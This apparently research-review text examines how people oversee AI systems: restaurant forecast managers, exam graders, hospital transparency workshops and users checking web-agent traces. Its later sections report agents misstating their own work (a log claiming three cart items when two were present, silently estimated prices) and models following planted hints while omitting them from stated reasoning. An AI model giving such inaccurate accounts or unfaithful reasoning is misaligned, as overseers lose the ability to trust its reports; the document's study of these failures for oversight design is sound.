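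The percentages don't show that the manager with the toolbar intervened more often, making 109 adjustments before and 185 after. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction fell, but their number rose from 54 to 81. Overshoots fell from 29 to 26, while adjustments that fell short, which always reduce the error, rose from 26 to 78. The toolbar seems to have led to more frequent but more cautious corrections.

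The manager with the events list made about as many adjustments as before. Adjustments in the wrong direction fell from 77 to 67, but overshoots rose from 14 to 27. This manager never lowered a forecast in the six weeks. The overshoots may have increased because a list of nearby events gives many reasons to expect more customers and few reasons to expect a drop. Vössing and colleagues attributed the managers' habit of raising forecasts to optimism and incomplete information. But a manager might also enter a high figure to be sure of having enough staff. The researchers scored the forecasts and not the schedules, so they would have counted a sensible precaution as an error.

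### Trust fell where decisions improved

At the end of each three-week period, each manager also rated 25 statements about the software on a scale from one to seven. The average rating for the AI's technical competence rose from 3.8 to 5.6 with the toolbar. The average for reliability fell from 3.8 to 3.0 with the events list, and the manager who used that list trusted the AI less but made better corrections to its forecasts.

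Each of these averages covers five answers from one person, so a single answer can change it a lot. The manager with the events list also rated the software as harder to understand, and the average fell from 5.8 to 4.6. Most of that fall came from one statement, about knowing how to use the system without knowing exactly how it works, which went from 6 to 1.

Vössing and colleagues had predicted that transparency would increase trust. They interpret the loss of trust as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms, often because people cannot tolerate their inevitable errors. But this manager still accepted about half of the forecasts, as before. The lower trust rating may have been justified, because the manager had seen that the AI ignored events, and the AI's error was 13% higher in those weeks than in the three before.

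The increase in trust at the other restaurant is harder to justify. The AI there also became about 9% less accurate, and it had been the less accurate of the two from the start. Seeing sensible data next to the forecast may have made the AI look more competent than it was. A company choosing between the features by their effect on trust would have kept the toolbar and dropped the events list, even though both managers' corrections had improved.

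Behaviour would also have been a poor measure of trust. The manager with the toolbar rated the AI higher but adjusted far more forecasts, which could be mistaken for a loss of trust. Vössing and colleagues suggest that control can build trust, so people may be more comfortable with a system they can correct.

A later, larger study suggests that the effect of transparency on trust also depends on the person's role. Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Transparent*, gave 335 people short scenarios about AI systems with different levels of risk, casting some as operators and others as end users. Participants rated the systems before and after seeing a transparency interface with global explanations, which describe how a system works in general rather than why it gave a particular answer. Afterward, both groups considered the systems more competent, but only the operators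 trusted them more. Willingness to accept the systems hardly changed in either group.

*AI cockpit enables better control over artificial intelligence* (University of Stuttgart, 2025) describes the project that included the study, which aimed to help people understand and control the decisions of AI systems. The statistical analysis by Jantzen and colleagues linked the operators' increase in trust entirely to their higher opinion of the systems' competence. That fits the manager with the toolbar, whose rating of competence rose most. But both restaurant managers were operators in this sense, and their trust moved in opposite directions, so what the screen shows must matter too, unless the difference came from the managers themselves. The study measured opinions about scenarios, so it can't show whether the operators' extra trust would have led to better decisions.

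### Other explanations for the improvement

The AI's forecasts became less accurate at both restaurants in the weeks when the managers had the new features, and the managers' performance improved only relative to those poorer forecasts. The final forecasts stayed about as accurate as before at the restaurant with the toolbar and became about 10% less accurate at the restaurant with the events list.

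The software normally retrained its model every night, but the researchers suspended this for the experiment so that changes in the AI would not obscure the effect of the features. A model that stops learning can miss a recent trend that the manager sees in the sales every evening, and a poor forecast is easier to improve than a good one. The managers' corrections may therefore have become more valuable without any help from the features. The season or an unusual few weeks could have had the same effect. The toolbar, at least, may still have helped its manager make up for the AI's decline. A third restaurant with no new feature over the same six weeks would have helped to separate these explanations.

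Differences between the managers are just as hard to rule out. Each feature had only one user, and the researchers did not assign the features at random. The manager who got the events list already adjusted forecasts more often and reported less faith in the software (2.6 against 3.6) and less personal attachment to it (3.2 against 5.0). If the two had swapped features, each manager's results might have been the same.

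The hundreds of hourly forecasts also make the trial look larger than it was. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction fell for both managers, but a fall as large as either one's would occur by chance about one time in six, even if every adjustment had been an independent decision. The adjustments were probably not independent, because the software spreads a day's forecast over its opening hours, so a manager who raised Saturday's total may have changed 15 hourly figures with one decision. Each manager went through only three planning rounds before the change and three after it.

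The managers used the features, opening parts of the toolbar 71 times, mostly for the weather, and the events list 25 times. But Vössing and colleagues give only these totals and do not compare the adjustments managers made after looking at a feature with those they made without looking. Such a comparison would have connected the features more closely to the decisions, although it would have its own problems, since managers probably look when a day seems unusual.

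Practice might also explain some of the change. Managers soon saw from sales figures whether raising a forecast had been a good idea, so they could have learned from the first three weeks. But they had used the software before, which makes a sudden improvement from practice less likely. Vössing and colleagues recommend that future systems also tell people whether their adjustments were correct. That would help managers learn and give them some of the performance information that the two features left out.

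In the online experiments on product demand, telling people what data an algorithm used also improved their corrections, which strengthens the evidence for the toolbar. No other forecasting study offers similar support for the events list.

### The suggestion about medicine and the courts

Vössing and colleagues write that their design knowledge "might be beneficial" for systems that need close human monitoring, such as "high-stakes decision-making in the medical or judicial domain". Their main reason is that decision-makers in many high-stakes settings, like restaurant managers, rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. They acknowledge that their approach limits how far the results generalize, that they don't know how the effects would develop over time, and that they could not measure how well the managers would have forecast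 without the AI.

*Design Theory Projectability* (Baskerville and Pries-Heje, 2014) borrows terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that can describe a suggestion of this kind. A design theory is "projectable" if people could apply it to new cases and no known case contradicts it. It is "projected" to a new case only once someone has built and evaluated a system there, and it becomes "entrenched" after many such cases. One example in the paper, a design theory for executive information systems (software that keeps senior managers informed), may never have led to a working system. Another is a framework for project teams whose members work in different places. Researchers evaluated it in one project at a bank, which then began rolling it out to 100 other projects.

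On this scale, Vössing and colleagues projected their two principles to two restaurants. For hospitals and courts, the principles were at most projectable, and even that depends on their wording. "Communicate the system's reasoning" is so broad that any failure can be blamed on the particular screen instead of the principle. If the principle is that communicating the reasoning improves decisions, some of the military and nuclear experiments already count against it. Baskerville and Pries-Heje also point out that judging whether knowledge will transfer requires a deep understanding of both settings, and Vössing and colleagues had interviewed restaurant planners but no doctors or judges.

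The restaurants also differ from hospitals and courts in what counts as an improvement. A bad forecast leads to some wasted wages or slow service, so a manager can reasonably accept a few more mistakes in exchange for many small gains. With the toolbar, the manager moved 27 more hourly forecasts in the wrong direction than before, but the adjustments as a whole reduced the average error. In a hospital or court, where each mistake would affect a patient or defendant, a lower average would not have made up for the extra mistakes.

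## Workshops with exam graders and hospital staff

Restaurant planners mostly described their needs to researchers in individual interviews. In a co-design workshop, prospective users also take part in the design. Researchers have recently used such workshops with exam graders in Germany and with staff, students and patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

### Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with six computer scientists and six psychologists with grading experience, who met in groups of three for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, each person received 41 answers to each of two exercises, a sample solution, and the points a language model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the AI's grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers had instructed the model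 to return only the points, so participants saw no explanation of how it had graded an answer.

In one programming question, students had to say when a function would stop. The function keeps subtracting two until it reaches exactly five, so it stops for odd numbers from five upwards and runs forever for everything else. One student forgot about even numbers and wrote that it stops for any number from five upwards and runs forever below five. The AI gave this answer 0 points out of 2. A grader might think it deserves partial credit but can't tell whether the AI's score accounted for that, so they have to mark the answer again.

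Most participants began by doing this for every answer, although their job was only to oversee the AI. They later called the approach inefficient. One psychologist blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. Another participant felt that a person, not the AI, had to be responsible for the grades. Participants also knew too little about the system to oversee it in any other way.

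The lack of reasons probably mattered a lot. A grader who sees only a number is in the same position as the doctor who sees only the word "discharge". But no group tried a version that gave reasons, so the workshops can't show whether reasons would have stopped the re-marking.

After discussion, participants suggested checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual answers, or those of students who had narrowly failed. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. These choices would catch different errors. Checking only narrow fails, for example, would push grades up, because it finds marks that are too low and misses marks that are too high. It also seemed more pleasant, as one participant who concentrated on saving students from unfair fails had a better time than the rest of the group, while another felt bad about taking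 points away.

The researchers did not score participants on how many wrong marks they found. They had asked participants to think about strategies rather than do the task as well as possible, so the workshops show which strategies people liked but not which ones worked.

### Four needs and twelve considerations

Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution, and contact with others. In the second session, participants sketched interfaces to meet these needs.

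To make the role clear, two groups removed the accept-or-reject decision for each answer and kept only a button to finish the task, because having to decide on each answer had encouraged them to mark every one. To give insight into the AI, participants sketched confidence scores, a summary of its grading policy, and highlights on the words that had decided a mark. One psychologist would have started with the marks the AI was least confident about, which helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

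The groups found meaning in protecting students from failing unfairly and in adding encouraging comments. To give graders contact with others, one group invented a "Board of Shame" where they could share funny answers. Others wanted the AI to be more sociable, and sketched a chatbot with a human name and a penguin that danced when a student did well.

The researchers' instructions may have influenced these results. They asked for ideas that would make checking easier and more fun, which helps to explain the penguin idea. They had also told participants at the start that such work can be tiring and frustrating, and that human oversight had failed to make AI systems more accurate. Participants then reported feeling frustrated and useless. The re-marking is stronger evidence, because participants did it even though the instructions described a different job.

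To turn the needs into general guidance, the researchers used the SMART model, a theory from organisational psychology about what makes work motivating and satisfying. Sterz and colleagues had argued that effective oversight requires people to keep their attention on the job and to want to prevent harm. A bored grader could have all the necessary information and still miss an error. The model has five parts, under which the researchers grouped twelve design considerations:

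| Work should be | Designers should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety in the skills used; a meaningful contribution |
| Open to mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of one's role; feedback on progress and impact |
| Autonomous | Control over when to work; control over how to monitor and intervene |
| Relational | Relationships with peers, with the people affected and with the AI |
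| Tolerable | A manageable workload; a clear division of tasks between person and AI |

These considerations are looser than design principles. One is to consider which information about the AI would help the user, which leaves the designers' original question unanswered. Faas and colleagues deliberately kept the considerations open because improving one aspect of the work can make another worse. For example, a human-like AI might make the job less lonely but also bias the grader's judgement.

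Some of the considerations also come more from the theory than from the participants. Graders rarely designed features to give themselves more control over timing, since the task wasn't urgent. Some even gave up control to make their role clearer. One group proposed that graders ask the AI to mark an answer again instead of changing the mark themselves. If the AI then repeated its mistake, the grader could not correct it and would lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

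### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tried out the considerations in a real job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each week they read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Many found this repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback had any effect.

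After two months, the researchers added a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save them for later, an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback, a page for sharing conversations with other tutors, and a way to message students. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

In a workshop about three weeks later, tutors praised the sharing page, and one said it created a sense of community. Yet in the questionnaires, all but one rated the work as equally or less relational than before. The researchers suggest that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the work offered. The tutors may also have praised the page out of politeness, since one of the researchers ran the workshop. With eight people and three weeks of use, it is hard to tell why the praise and the ratings differed.

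Ratings of mastery, by contrast, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth, although tutors still complained in the workshop that they couldn't see whether their feedback mattered. A designer who relied only on the discussion would have overrated the sharing page and perhaps underrated the changes aimed at mastery.

Tutors' behavior sometimes revealed needs they had not mentioned. At the first workshop, six weeks into the course, nobody mentioned needing contact with other tutors. It later emerged that tutors had been sharing conversations through private channels before the page existed. Observing their work might have revealed this need sooner.

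Tutors also gave contradictory feedback. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. No interface could have solved this, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team or another responsible party has to set the standard. Without a standard, researchers also can't count a monitor's errors. This study measured how tutors experienced the work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

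### Six linked workshops in Geneva

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Geneva project's six one-hour workshops on what people want to know about AI in a hospital. Later workshops built on the results of earlier ones. The researchers selected 31 of 44 applicants, and four more people joined later. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session. Only 11 of the original 31 were health professionals. The others included patients, carers, software developers, administrators and medical students.

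The first workshop in *Designing for Trust* (Espinhal Amaro, 2026) combined a questionnaire with four focus groups. Of the 29 questionnaire respondents, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 considered it important or very important. Workshop participants responded to seven open prompts on sticky notes before discussing them. The researchers sorted 275 remarks into ten themes, such as where the AI's answers come from and how it works.

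Participants then sorted 18 cards, each naming something a hospital could disclose or provide, into essential, useful and accessory, and were asked to ignore feasibility. The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked first, with 84% calling it essential. The factors that determined a decision, the model's confidence, and documentation of its training data followed at 68% each. *A Zoo of AI Transparency Indicators* (Bjelogrlic, 2026) reports 25 participants, so these percentages correspond to 21 and 17 people.

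The researchers had taken the candidate cards from the EU's AI Act, a Swiss e-government standard and a Stanford University transparency index. So despite the open start, the cards came from the kind of expert documents that the project was meant to complement. Participants kept bringing up data confidentiality and patient consent, which the cards did not cover, but the researchers added these only in the last workshop.

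**Minimum thresholds.** In the third workshop, participants rated how much transparency they would need on each item, from 1 to 10, before they accepted an AI in five scenarios. They gave these ratings again after the briefing in the fourth workshop, with the following averages:

| What the AI does | Minimum transparency required |
|---|---|
| Answers questions from patients | 6.54 |
| Summarises documents for clinicians | 7.18 |
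| Decides who is seen first | 7.44 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 |
| Recommends treatment | 7.71 |

Participants wanted more transparency as the AI became more involved in care, which fits World Health Organization guidance that scrutiny should increase with risk. But more than half of the increase came between the first two scenarios, and ratings for diagnosis and treatment were almost the same. Individual ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations typically between two and four points. The pattern didn't hold for every item. Participants wanted the most transparency about human review when the AI decided who was seen first (9.0), and less when it recommended treatment (8.2).

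Such a number is also hard to design from, because designers cannot tell how a screen that scores 7 differs from one that scores 8.

The technical briefing lasted up to 20 minutes and covered methods for explaining AI decisions and their limits. Afterwards, the average rating for each scenario rose by at most 0.25 points, far less than the differences between participants. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI is no substitute for building transparency into the system. Their discussion also mentions a growing appetite for transparency, but the changes were too small to support that claim. A longer course might have had more effect, and participants had only 25 minutes to give 90 ratings, about 17 seconds each.

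At a legal round table, lawyers answered questions from the two previous workshops on subjects such as liability, consent, medical confidentiality and how much explanation the law requires. The researchers used the answers to draft proposals for the final workshop, including notices about data handling, a charter for governing AI, and stronger external audits.

**Votes on solutions.** Eight small groups rated each of 151 proposed solutions as unacceptable (0), in need of rework (1) or satisfactory (2). The researchers accepted 79 solutions without changes and rejected 2. Another 26 needed rework, and 44 needed discussion because their average rating was high but the groups disagreed.

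### Different questions, different priorities

The order of priorities changed with the question. The table compares the card sort, the thresholds averaged over all five scenarios, and the average votes on solutions:

| Item | Called essential | Minimum transparency (1–10) | Rating of solutions (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of a decision | 84% | 8.24 | 1.86 |
| Determining factors | 68% | 8.56 | 1.75 |
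| Model confidence | 68% | 8.66 | 1.50 |
| Notice that AI is used | 60% | 8.20 | 1.51 |
| Performance and bias reports | 32% | 8.10 | 1.58 |
| Environmental impact of training | 4% | 3.86 | None proposed |

Human review ranked first in the card sort but had the third-highest threshold, behind confidence and determining factors. Performance and bias reports, which would show a doctor how often the system is wrong, had the fifth-highest threshold of the 18 items, although only eight people called them essential.

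Participants set their highest threshold for the model's confidence, but they rated its proposed solutions second lowest of all the items. People can agree that they want to know how sure an AI is and still dislike the available ways of showing it, which the card sort alone would not have revealed.

The top result is also little help in deciding what to show a monitor. A patient who asks for human review wants a person to check the AI's decision, but a doctor who already checks every recommendation needs to know what to look at. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers, whose priorities differed by role. The Geneva percentages, however, combine answers from people who would use the AI's advice and people who would live with the consequences.

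One of the proposals participants rejected was to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. This is surprising, because 60% had called it essential to tell people when AI is used. Bjelogrlic and colleagues don't explain the rejection. Participants may have worried about extra paperwork, or about how a court would interpret such a note. But a doctor may need this record to justify a treatment. Users' votes aren't enough to decide which records a hospital should keep for accountability, particularly if those users might be held to account.

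### Whether the procedure transfers

Bjelogrlic and colleagues claim that other hospitals can reuse their procedure but should not adopt their results. The participants were volunteers at one hospital, under one country's laws, and were probably more curious about AI than most. Another hospital would start with its own open prompts and build the later workshops around the concerns participants raised. For example, it might add a session on fairness or replace the legal round table with a short briefing. The researchers have published their questionnaires, scenarios and instructions for other hospitals to use.

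The paper's caution about its results is justified. The claim about the procedure is plausible but rests on one hospital. The procedure is projectable to other hospitals, in Baskerville and Pries-Heje's terms, but nobody has yet tried it in one. It is also unclear how much the open prompts determined what followed, because the paper says both that the six-workshop structure was fixed in advance and that the later workshops were derived from the first.

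The procedure would also be hard to prove wrong. The researchers count acceptance, rework and rejection all as useful results, so almost any set of votes would count as a success. Running the workshops with two separate panels at the same hospital would be a stricter test. If the panels produced very different lists, the lists would depend more on who attended than on what the hospital needed.

A more basic limit is that nobody in Geneva accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a case. The researchers acknowledge that they collected "stated preferences, not measured reliance behaviour". Their participants' interest in confidence and determining factors fits the aim of knowing when to trust an AI, but it doesn't show that displaying either would improve decisions. Radiology experts quoted in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also asked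 for confidence levels, along with heatmaps that mark which parts of an image influenced the AI's output. The agreement between the two groups makes it more likely that hospital staff commonly want to see confidence levels.

The hospital could test whether clinicians tell right advice from wrong more often with the confidence display than without it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues plan to add accepted solutions to AI tools already in use at the hospital and measure appropriate reliance. Until then, the votes are better evidence of what staff and patients would tolerate than of what would make care safer. Knowing what they would tolerate is still useful, because a display can't help clinicians who refuse to use it.

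### Principles built from published needs

In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) derived principles for healthcare AI from needs identified in published interviews with clinicians, a framework for explainable AI in medicine, and EU policy documents. They ran no workshops. Under their principle of Transparent Design, developers should be able to show what drove a prediction for a particular patient and how the system works in general. Operable Design requires accurate probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and predictable behaviour when data are missing or the patients differ from those in the training data.

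This approach leads to requirements that engineers can check before any clinician uses the system. One is calibration, which means predicted risks match how often the event happens. Suppose a system predicts a 10% risk of a complication for each of 300 patients, and 45 of them (15%) have one. It predicts a 40% risk for each of another 100 patients, and 60 of them (60%) have one. The predictions are off by 5 percentage points for the larger group and 20 for the smaller. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of patients, which here is (300 × 5 + 100 × 20) ÷ 400 = 8.75 percentage points.

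Workshop participants who ask for a confidence score are unlikely to ask for this calculation, but the score could mislead them without it. The psychologist who wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about would have checked the wrong ones first if the AI had been confident in its errors.

Bakumenko and colleagues also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. A case may be ambiguous given the available information, or the system may have seen too few similar patients. A doctor might order another test if the case is ambiguous, but disregard the advice if the system has seen too few similar patients. She can't tell which problem she has from a single confidence figure, such as the one on the Geneva card.

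Explanations need checking too. If a system attributes a prediction to a patient's blood pressure, engineers can remove that reading and see whether the prediction changes substantially. If it doesn't, the explanation probably misrepresents how the system works, even if users like it.

The weakness of the approach is its reliance on what clinicians told other researchers about other systems. Bakumenko and colleagues argue for showing how a system combines its data sources, citing a clinician who wanted to know the equation and its weights. But clinicians quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, complained about having to look through several pages. The review recommends showing the main information first and leaving the details for those who want them. That might satisfy both groups, or the details might go unread.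 Bakumenko and colleagues accept that only user studies can establish whether a system is usable and useful, and offer their principles as preparation for such studies.

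## Users checking the work of a computer-using AI agent

Doctors, restaurant managers and exam graders judge one piece of AI advice at a time, whereas an AI agent that uses a computer carries out a whole task before presenting the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and gets back an address. To find it, the agent had to open a listings site, search for the city, apply a student filter and sort by price. The address would look just as plausible if the agent had searched the wrong place.

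The record of a computer-using agent's work on a task is called a trace. It contains the agent's plan, its actions in the browser and other programs (known as tool calls), screenshots, and the agent's stated reasons. While operators of uncrewed vehicles judged a plan before it was carried out, on a display whose contents engineers had chosen, an agent's user often sees the trace only after the agent has acted. A doctor who receives the transcript of an AI's interview with a patient is in the same position. The agent also wrote much of the text that the user is checking.

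Watching the agent work defeats much of the purpose of delegating to it. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent's reasoning too closely made the user "more of a maintainer of AI". Closer involvement may not help much with errors either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* that the choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. Yet 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in a survey cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relied mainly on human evaluation.

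### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots.

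In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

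Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. They wanted an overview with details they could open, and many preferred screenshots to text. They also needed to see the choices the agent had made for them. For example, it assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price, and only two participants noticed. It would be tiresome if the agent stopped to ask about every such choice, so the researchers decided to list the assumptions afterwards.

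The second study used three kinds of handmade summary. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions behind the answer and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement met.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
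|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each summary had its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent searched, filtered and compared, as a sensible person would, without showing that it filtered for the wrong thing.

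Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference but first for how well it would help them check an answer. The first study provides little evidence that the trace helps users do this.

### The redesigned interface

The researchers built the final interface around the specification. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. It listed the assumptions below the requirements. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant passage of the trace and a highlighted screenshot, with a link to the website.

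Twelve new participants each checked eight finished answers, four with the original trace and four with the redesign. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could browse the web freely, and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Original trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
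| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The redesign did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

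Users' confidence also became a worse guide to whether the answer they accepted was right. With the original trace, they were on average 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the redesign, they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong one. A company that rechecked only hesitant approvals would have found some of the errors under the old design, but probably few under the new one.

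With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. The increase in confidence about missed errors was large, but its 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero. The interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero, so the interface may not really save time.

The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They assigned the ticks by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. The agent's claim then looked to the user like an independent check. But the researchers changed many parts of the screen at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the ticks. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

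Programmers show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants were told in advance that the checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

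Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the work was more useful than asking how confident they were. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, while their confidence hardly differed. An obvious failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

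### Why more detail can make an agent harder to understand

In *HANSEL*, Zhang and colleagues went through the logs of 96 web tasks and marked the steps containing evidence a person would need to verify the answer. The average task had about 12 steps, of which only three contained such evidence. The others were mostly page loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Each addition to the log makes the useful steps harder to find for someone who reads all of it.

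Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, cite several earlier studies in which more execution detail made agents harder to understand. Their own experiment shows another weakness of step lists, which leave out how the steps depend on each other. In one task, an agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet and skip those already there. It read the existing reviews, then ignored them and added everything. A log entry recording that the agent had read the existing reviews would falsely reassure a user.

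Wu and colleagues built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished trace into a graph. Each box is a step that the user can open to see its inputs and outputs, and lines show where the data went next. In the review task, the graph had no line from the existing reviews to the step that should have used them. Two of six participants with the graph realised that the task had failed, compared with none of five without it.

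The 20 participants all used AI agents regularly. They reviewed some tasks with only the chat window, which showed the agent's progress and result, and others with the graph as well. They judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. They also recalled more of the agent's main steps with the graph (94%) than without it (78%). Because the graph added information, the experiment suggests that people can use more detail when the screen organises it.

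The errors differed from those in the Magentic-UI study, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the flowchart's poor results there. In Wu and colleagues' most successful case, the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations, and the mistake was visible in the shape of the graph. Five of six participants caught it with the graph and one of six without it. In another case, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a location in Europe. The graph looked normal, and three of six participants caught the error with it, compared with two of six without it. A graph helps users catch a missing or misdirected step, but helps much less with a step that the agent carried out badly.

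Every task participants reviewed contained an error, so rejecting everything would have earned a perfect score. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed, and the study can't show how much good work they would have rejected. However, most participants who found the errors visible in the graph's structure said the graph had helped them do so.

Accuracy also varied with what participants checked. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the graph were right in 0 of 2. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the original request against the output, were right in 17 of 23. This difference may partly reflect that careful people are more likely to compare sources, but a screen can at least make comparison easier by showing the request, the result and the relevant step side by side.

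### Fourteen principles from 106 papers

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, took a different route and ran no user studies. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, for papers since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. From 216 results they kept 106 papers, sorted the findings into themes, and tried the resulting principles on existing agents before settling on 14:

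| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| At the start | Set accurate expectations; match human likeness to the task; make clear what kind of relationship the agent offers |
| During interaction | Negotiate control; make intent transparent; use suitable social cues; time interruptions carefully |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's current state; remember the user's goals and values; prevent unhealthy dependency; behave consistently |
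| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair; match recovery to the type of failure; combine explanations with acknowledgement of mistakes |

A synthesis like this covers problems that a one-hour session with 12 people would not reveal. For example, nobody in the Magentic-UI studies used the agent long enough to become dependent on it. Zhu and colleagues also argue that developers should not judge agents only by what they can do alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

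The transparency principle is to make the agent's reasoning and intentions visible, explained in as much depth as suits the task and the user's expertise. This is too general to distinguish between the flowchart, the citation summary and the specification. All three could satisfy it, yet users correctly identified wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on the format.

Some of the principles are also based on few studies. The principle on sharing repair comes mainly from one study of what users preferred when a chatbot misunderstood them. The search also missed relevant work. It could not have found the paper by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, because the title contains neither "design" nor "human-agent".

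Zhu and colleagues used the principles to rate nine agents on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT scored highest at +1.14, and the companion service Character.ai scored lowest at −0.36. Such ratings can help a design team find neglected problems, but nobody measured whether users of the higher-rated agents caught more errors.

Many of the 106 papers studied scripted or rule-based agents. Zhu and colleagues argue that the principles will last because they describe the relationship between person and agent, whatever the technology. This is convincing for a principle such as letting users override the agent, but less so for transparency, because a rule-based system can display the rule it applied, while a language model's explanation is itself generated text, as Ashoo noted.

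### Whether stated reasons reflect what produced the answer

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A user who read that reasoning would see an argument for B and no sign of the hint.

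Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models contradicted themselves, for example by answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" In some cases from the paper's own experiments, the reasoning contained nothing false but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

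Du and colleagues asked whether a reader can tell which steps of the reasoning mattered. They cut a model's reasoning off at a given step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability when the step is included:

advantage = probability with the step − probability without it

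In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This sentence looks no more important than the first on the page, but it raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

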